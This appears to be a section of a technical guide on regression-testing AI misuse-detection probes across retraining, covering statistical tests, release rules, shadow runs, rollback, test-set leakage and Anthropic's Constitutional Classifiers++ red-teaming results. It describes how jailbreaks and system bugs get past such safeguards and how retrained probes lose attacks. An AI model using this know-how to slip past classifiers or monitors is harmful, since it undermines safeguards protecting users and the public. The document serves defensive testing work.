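All 16 regressions that Hossain and colleagues flagged came from tests with minor changes to spacing, capital letters or spelling, and none from changes designed for a particular task, such as inserting a negation. This is a reason to include some attacks with trivial alterations in the test suite. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats it as a separate kind of regression when the new version still classifies an input correctly but has become easier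 to fool with a small change to that input.

The change in recall on a family of n prompts is

R_new − R_old = (gained − lost)/n

where "lost" counts the attacks that only the old version catches and "gained" counts those that only the new one catches. If a version loses ten attacks and gains ten others, its recall is unchanged, but the ten lost attacks may all use the same encoding. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, the corrected test code made five tests worse and six better, while accuracy moved by 0.2 points. Someone should therefore read the lost prompts and look for what they have in common. This applies even if the developer replays old attacks, since *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* reports that retraining on old and new data together still causes many negative flips.

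### How many prompts each family needs

Suppose a family has 50 test prompts. The old version catches 48 and the new one 43, with six lost and one gained. McNemar's test asks whether this could be chance, using only the seven prompts on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, is

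p = 2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷ = 0.125

The fall in recall from 96% to 86% is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 200 prompts and the same rates, the new version would miss 24 prompts that the old one caught and catch four that the old one missed, and p would be about 0.0002.

This is the exact form of the test. A common approximation needs at least 25 disagreements, according to *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017), and many families will have fewer. The exact form is conservative with small samples. The mid-p version, preferred in an appendix to *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), counts only half the probability of the observed result, which gives p = 0.07 for the 50 prompts.

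Scoring the same prompts with both versions also saves work. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons between language models and found that a paired test needed fewer prompts than an unpaired one, by a median factor of 2.15. If l is the true share of prompts lost and g the share gained, the number needed is

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × (l + g − (l − g)²)/(l − g)²

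Here z₁ depends on how often the developer will tolerate a false alarm, and is 1.96 for one family tested at the 5% level. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real loss.

Testing 20 families at the 5% level gives too many false alarms. If nothing has changed and the 20 tests are independent, each with a true 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each family has to reach p < 0.0025, which raises z₁ to 3.02. The table applies when the new version gains 2% of the prompts.

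| True fall in recall | Prompts needed, one family | Prompts needed per family, 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40 | 75 |
| 10 points | 103 | 195 |
| 5 points | 275 | 523 |

With 50 prompts, the exact test would detect a real ten-point fall only about a third of the time, even at the 5% level. Test sets for language models can also be too small. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), 500 test items give a 25% chance of detecting a difference between two classifiers, and 2,000 give nearly 80%.

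These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. Results for ten versions of one request will often change together, so 200 prompts built from 20 requests give much less information than 200 separate ones. Kotawala found that four of nine gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard were too small for its test set to resolve. When he allowed for similarity between questions on the same subject, the count rose to six.

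### A release rule

If a developer blocks a new version only when testing finds a significant loss, a version with a real loss is more likely to pass on a small test set. The 50-prompt result above was not significant, but it is compatible with a fall of up to 18 points. The developer needs evidence that any loss is small, which a non-inferiority test can provide. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies such tests to software updates. To pass, an update can be worse than the reference version by no more than a set margin on any measure, and must be better on at least one.

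For a probe, let d be the observed change in recall on a family, and l and g the observed shares lost and gained. The family passes if

d − 1.645 × √((l + g − d²)/n) > −margin

The left side is an approximate lower limit for the true change, with 95% confidence. If there are very few flips, an exact interval is safer. Here are four families from an invented release test, with 200 prompts each and a margin of ten points:

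| Family | Caught by old | Caught by new | Lost | Gained | Lower limit | McNemar p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 150 | 156 | 6 | 12 | −0.5 points | 0.24 | Pass |
| Long prompts | 188 | 184 | 7 | 3 | −4.6 points | 0.34 | Pass |
| Narratives | 130 | 118 | 20 | 8 | −10.3 points | 0.04 | Fail, unclear |
| Encoded text | 192 | 172 | 24 | 4 | −14.2 points | 0.0002 | Fail, confirmed |

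The p-value helps the developer decide what to do after a failure. The loss on encoded text is almost certainly real, so the developer should revise the training data, perhaps by giving encoded text more weight in the replay set. For narratives, p is above 0.0025, so testers should write another 200 prompts and the developer should repeat the test on those alone.

This rule needs no correction for the number of families, because a version has to pass on every one. A version that has really lost ten points on one family has about a 5% chance of passing on that family, however many others are tested. But with more families, a version that has lost nothing is more likely to fail on at least one by chance. The next table gives that probability for 20 families and a ten-point margin, assuming gains and losses are equally common.

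| Prompts per family | 4% of verdicts change | 10% of verdicts change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 70% | over 99% |
| 100 | about 4% | about 75% |
| 200 | under 1% | about 6% |

A reasonable target is therefore 200 prompts per family, or 4,000 in all. The developer may want a margin of five points for the families that could do the most harm. With that margin and 200 prompts per family, a version with no real loss would fail about half the time even if only 4% of verdicts changed. With 400 prompts per family, it would fail about 2% of the time.

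The rule should also set a minimum recall for each attack family. If the new version misses none of 59 prompts from a family, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate for that family is below 5%, because a probe with a 5% miss rate would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts without a miss.

A minimum also guards against slow decline. If each monthly version's recall on one attack family is four points lower than the last, each version could pass a ten-point margin, but recall would fall 48 points in a year. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. In simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon, it happened regularly under simple approval policies, including one that compared each update only with the last approved version. Policies that also tested against earlier approved versions kept it under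 control without blocking many good updates. A probe's developer can choose one well-tested version as a reference and require each release to pass against both that version and the current one.

Whoever writes the rule should do so before seeing the results, because it is easy to excuse a failure afterwards. Medical regulators have made this a formal process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The earlier FDA proposal that Feng, Emerson and Simon discuss would let a company update an approved device without a new review if it followed a procedure agreed in advance.

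### Differences between training runs

Attention probes trained on the same data can differ because of the seed, the number that sets their random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues say that large error bars on several of their results made it difficult to recommend one probe design. For a regularised logistic probe, the only source of random variation is the sample of traffic used for training.

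To measure how much recall varies between training runs, the developer can fit the new version five times, with different seeds or different random parts of the traffic sample, and compare recall on each attack family. If recall on a family has a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two versions trained on equivalent data has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. A six-point fall may therefore not be caused by the new traffic.

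Such a fall still matters, because users get one probe, not the average of five. But picking another of the five may be an easier remedy. The developer should choose it using separate development prompts, then run the suite only on the chosen probe. Otherwise, the chosen probe may just be the one that was luckiest on the suite.

### Shadow runs and rollback

Running a second probe on all live traffic takes almost no extra compute. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a release system in which a new version never overwrites the old one. The two run side by side, and the operator can return to the old one immediately. *Persona Guardrail* adds a stage between the shadow run and full release, in which the new version makes real decisions for a limited share of traffic. The developers use the same frozen copy for testing, the shadow run and release, and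 a person must approve each activation.

A shadow run is good at finding new false alarms and faults in the surrounding system. On the hypothetical service, the new probe flags about 20,000 conversations a week. If people label a random sample of 500, they can estimate the share of wrong flags to within about four percentage points.

A disagreement between the old and new versions doesn't show which one is wrong. In *Persona Guardrail*, a stronger model judges sampled conversations without seeing the safeguard's decision. Reviewers then check the cases where the model and the safeguard disagree, along with some where they agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss every attack that both get wrong.

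For rare attacks, a shadow run can't replace the suite. If recall on the encoded request has fallen from 90% to 40%, a four-week shadow run will produce about two conversations that only the old version flags, possibly among thousands of other disagreements. The developer is more likely to find those two if people read every conversation that contains encoded text and that only the old version flagged.

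After the release, the developer should keep the old version running in shadow mode for a few weeks, because anything only it flags may be an attack the new version misses. The developer should also decide in advance when to switch back to the old version, such as if the false-positive rate exceeds 0.2% or the new version fails on the stored attacks used for monitoring.

A rollback has to restore the old weights, threshold and text around each prompt together. Combining the old weights with the new threshold would create a version that nobody has tested. If the backbone is also changing, the developer needs to refit and test the fallback probe before the update. If the developer retrained to catch a new attack, going back to the old probe lets that attack through again. Running both probes with adjusted thresholds avoids this.

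### Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues provide the most detailed public example of testing a misuse probe before use. They collected about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train classifiers, to keep familiar attack styles out of the test. This is stricter than only keeping individual training prompts out of the test, because one person's attacks often resemble each other.

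When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe let through about 1.4% of the successful attacks. It did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked best. The researchers chose the weights for such averages on the test set, which makes the results slightly too favourable. However, equal weights did almost as well.

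The final system uses the probe to decide which conversations go to the larger classifier. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system directly. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five such attacks in 569,000 attempts. The paper ranks the new system as the most robust, but the counts are very small. If the two systems were equally robust, the new one would still do at least this well about half the time by chance.

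The study compares different systems, not successive retrainings of one probe, and it reports overall attack success instead of recall for each attack family. It therefore doesn't show whether any version lost an attack that an earlier one caught. A developer could still borrow its methods by testing the old and new probes on attacks from red-teamers whose work wasn't used in training, setting both probes to the same refusal rate, and running the new one in shadow mode for a month. The developer could also record which attacks in each family were caught by only one of the two probes.

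### How a suite loses its value

A suite becomes misleading if its prompts get into the training data, and monitoring can cause this by accident. If the developer sends the suite through the live service every week to check the deployed probe, the 2% traffic sample will pick up some of its prompts each time. After a year, about 65% of the suite will have entered the training data. The developer should mark test traffic and exclude it from sampling.

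Close copies cause the same problem. *Persona Guardrail* keeps near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign on one side of the split, and limits how many examples can come from one source. Searching for similar text across the suite and the training data before each retraining will find most of the copies these measures miss. Hossain and colleagues also store a digital fingerprint of their test files, which would reveal whether anyone had changed them between versions.

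Even if no prompt leaks, the developer can overfit to the suite by using it to choose among candidates. Suppose 20 probes all have a true recall of 90% on a family with 100 test prompts. Chance moves each measured recall by about three points, so the best of the 20 would score about 95% or 96% if their errors were independent. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that repeated choices like this can easily overfit a test set, and proposes a way to limit what each use reveals about it.

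A developer can also learn something about the test set from a bare "pass" or "fail". *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) calculates how large a test set must be if a developer sees each result and could use it to adjust the next version. Measuring accuracy to within five percentage points for 32 versions, with 99.99% reliability, takes 6,279 examples, and measuring it to within one point takes 156,955. The ease.ml/ci system counts how often a test set has been used, requests a new one when the limit is reached, and releases the old one to the developers.

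The formulas require 150 prompts to estimate a single recall figure once, to within ten percentage points with 95% reliability. Running twelve monthly tests on the same prompts requires 275 if the results stay hidden from the developers, and 566 if the developers see whether each test passed or failed. If they see separate results for 20 attack families each month, the same reasoning gives about 8,500.

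These worst cases assume a developer who exploits every result, and the evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks after years of use. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but repeated use had caused little or no overfitting, and the models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones.

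Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, warn that this may not hold when a test reports many scores. They simulated an attack on four language-model benchmarks that used the published scores to build a system with an inflated result. The system took first place without deserving it in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new records for the overall score, and in 95% when the attacker saw scores for separate tasks. But the attack used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. The risk from testing twelve releases a year is small compared with the large risk from trying hundreds of training settings on the suite.

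A developer can keep most of the benefit of family-level results by dividing the suite into an open part and a sealed part. The developers use the open part for development and monitoring. Another team holds the sealed part, runs it only on final candidates, and tells the developers which families failed without showing them the prompts. In the hypothetical red-team set, the 2,000 existing prompts could be the open part, and testers would write the 4,000 sealed ones.

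The sealed part also becomes outdated as attackers change their methods. Each year, the developer could move a quarter of it into the replay set and have testers write replacements. The developer should then test both the deployed version and the candidate on the new prompts, because recall on last year's suite isn't comparable with recall on this year's. When testers learn of a new attack family, the developer should score the current probe on it before training on any examples. This is one of the few direct measurements of how well the probe detects attack families absent from its training data.

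Fresh red-teaming can find weaknesses that stored prompts may miss, because testers can adapt their attacks to the new version. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks even when the classifier is sound, so testers should attack the complete system and not just the probe.

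### What a pass does not prove

A new version that passes is unlikely to be worse than the old one by more than the margin, on the families and at the false-positive rate tested. It may still have lost a few points of recall on every family. It can also pass on a family that the old version already missed, which is another reason to set a minimum recall.

The result also applies only to the combination of probe, threshold, backbone and surrounding text that the developer tested.

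A version that passes may still fail against a determined attacker. In the paid red-teaming of Anthropic's earlier two-stage system, no single jailbreak got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert red-teamers outside that programme later found jailbreaks that worked across the target questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.
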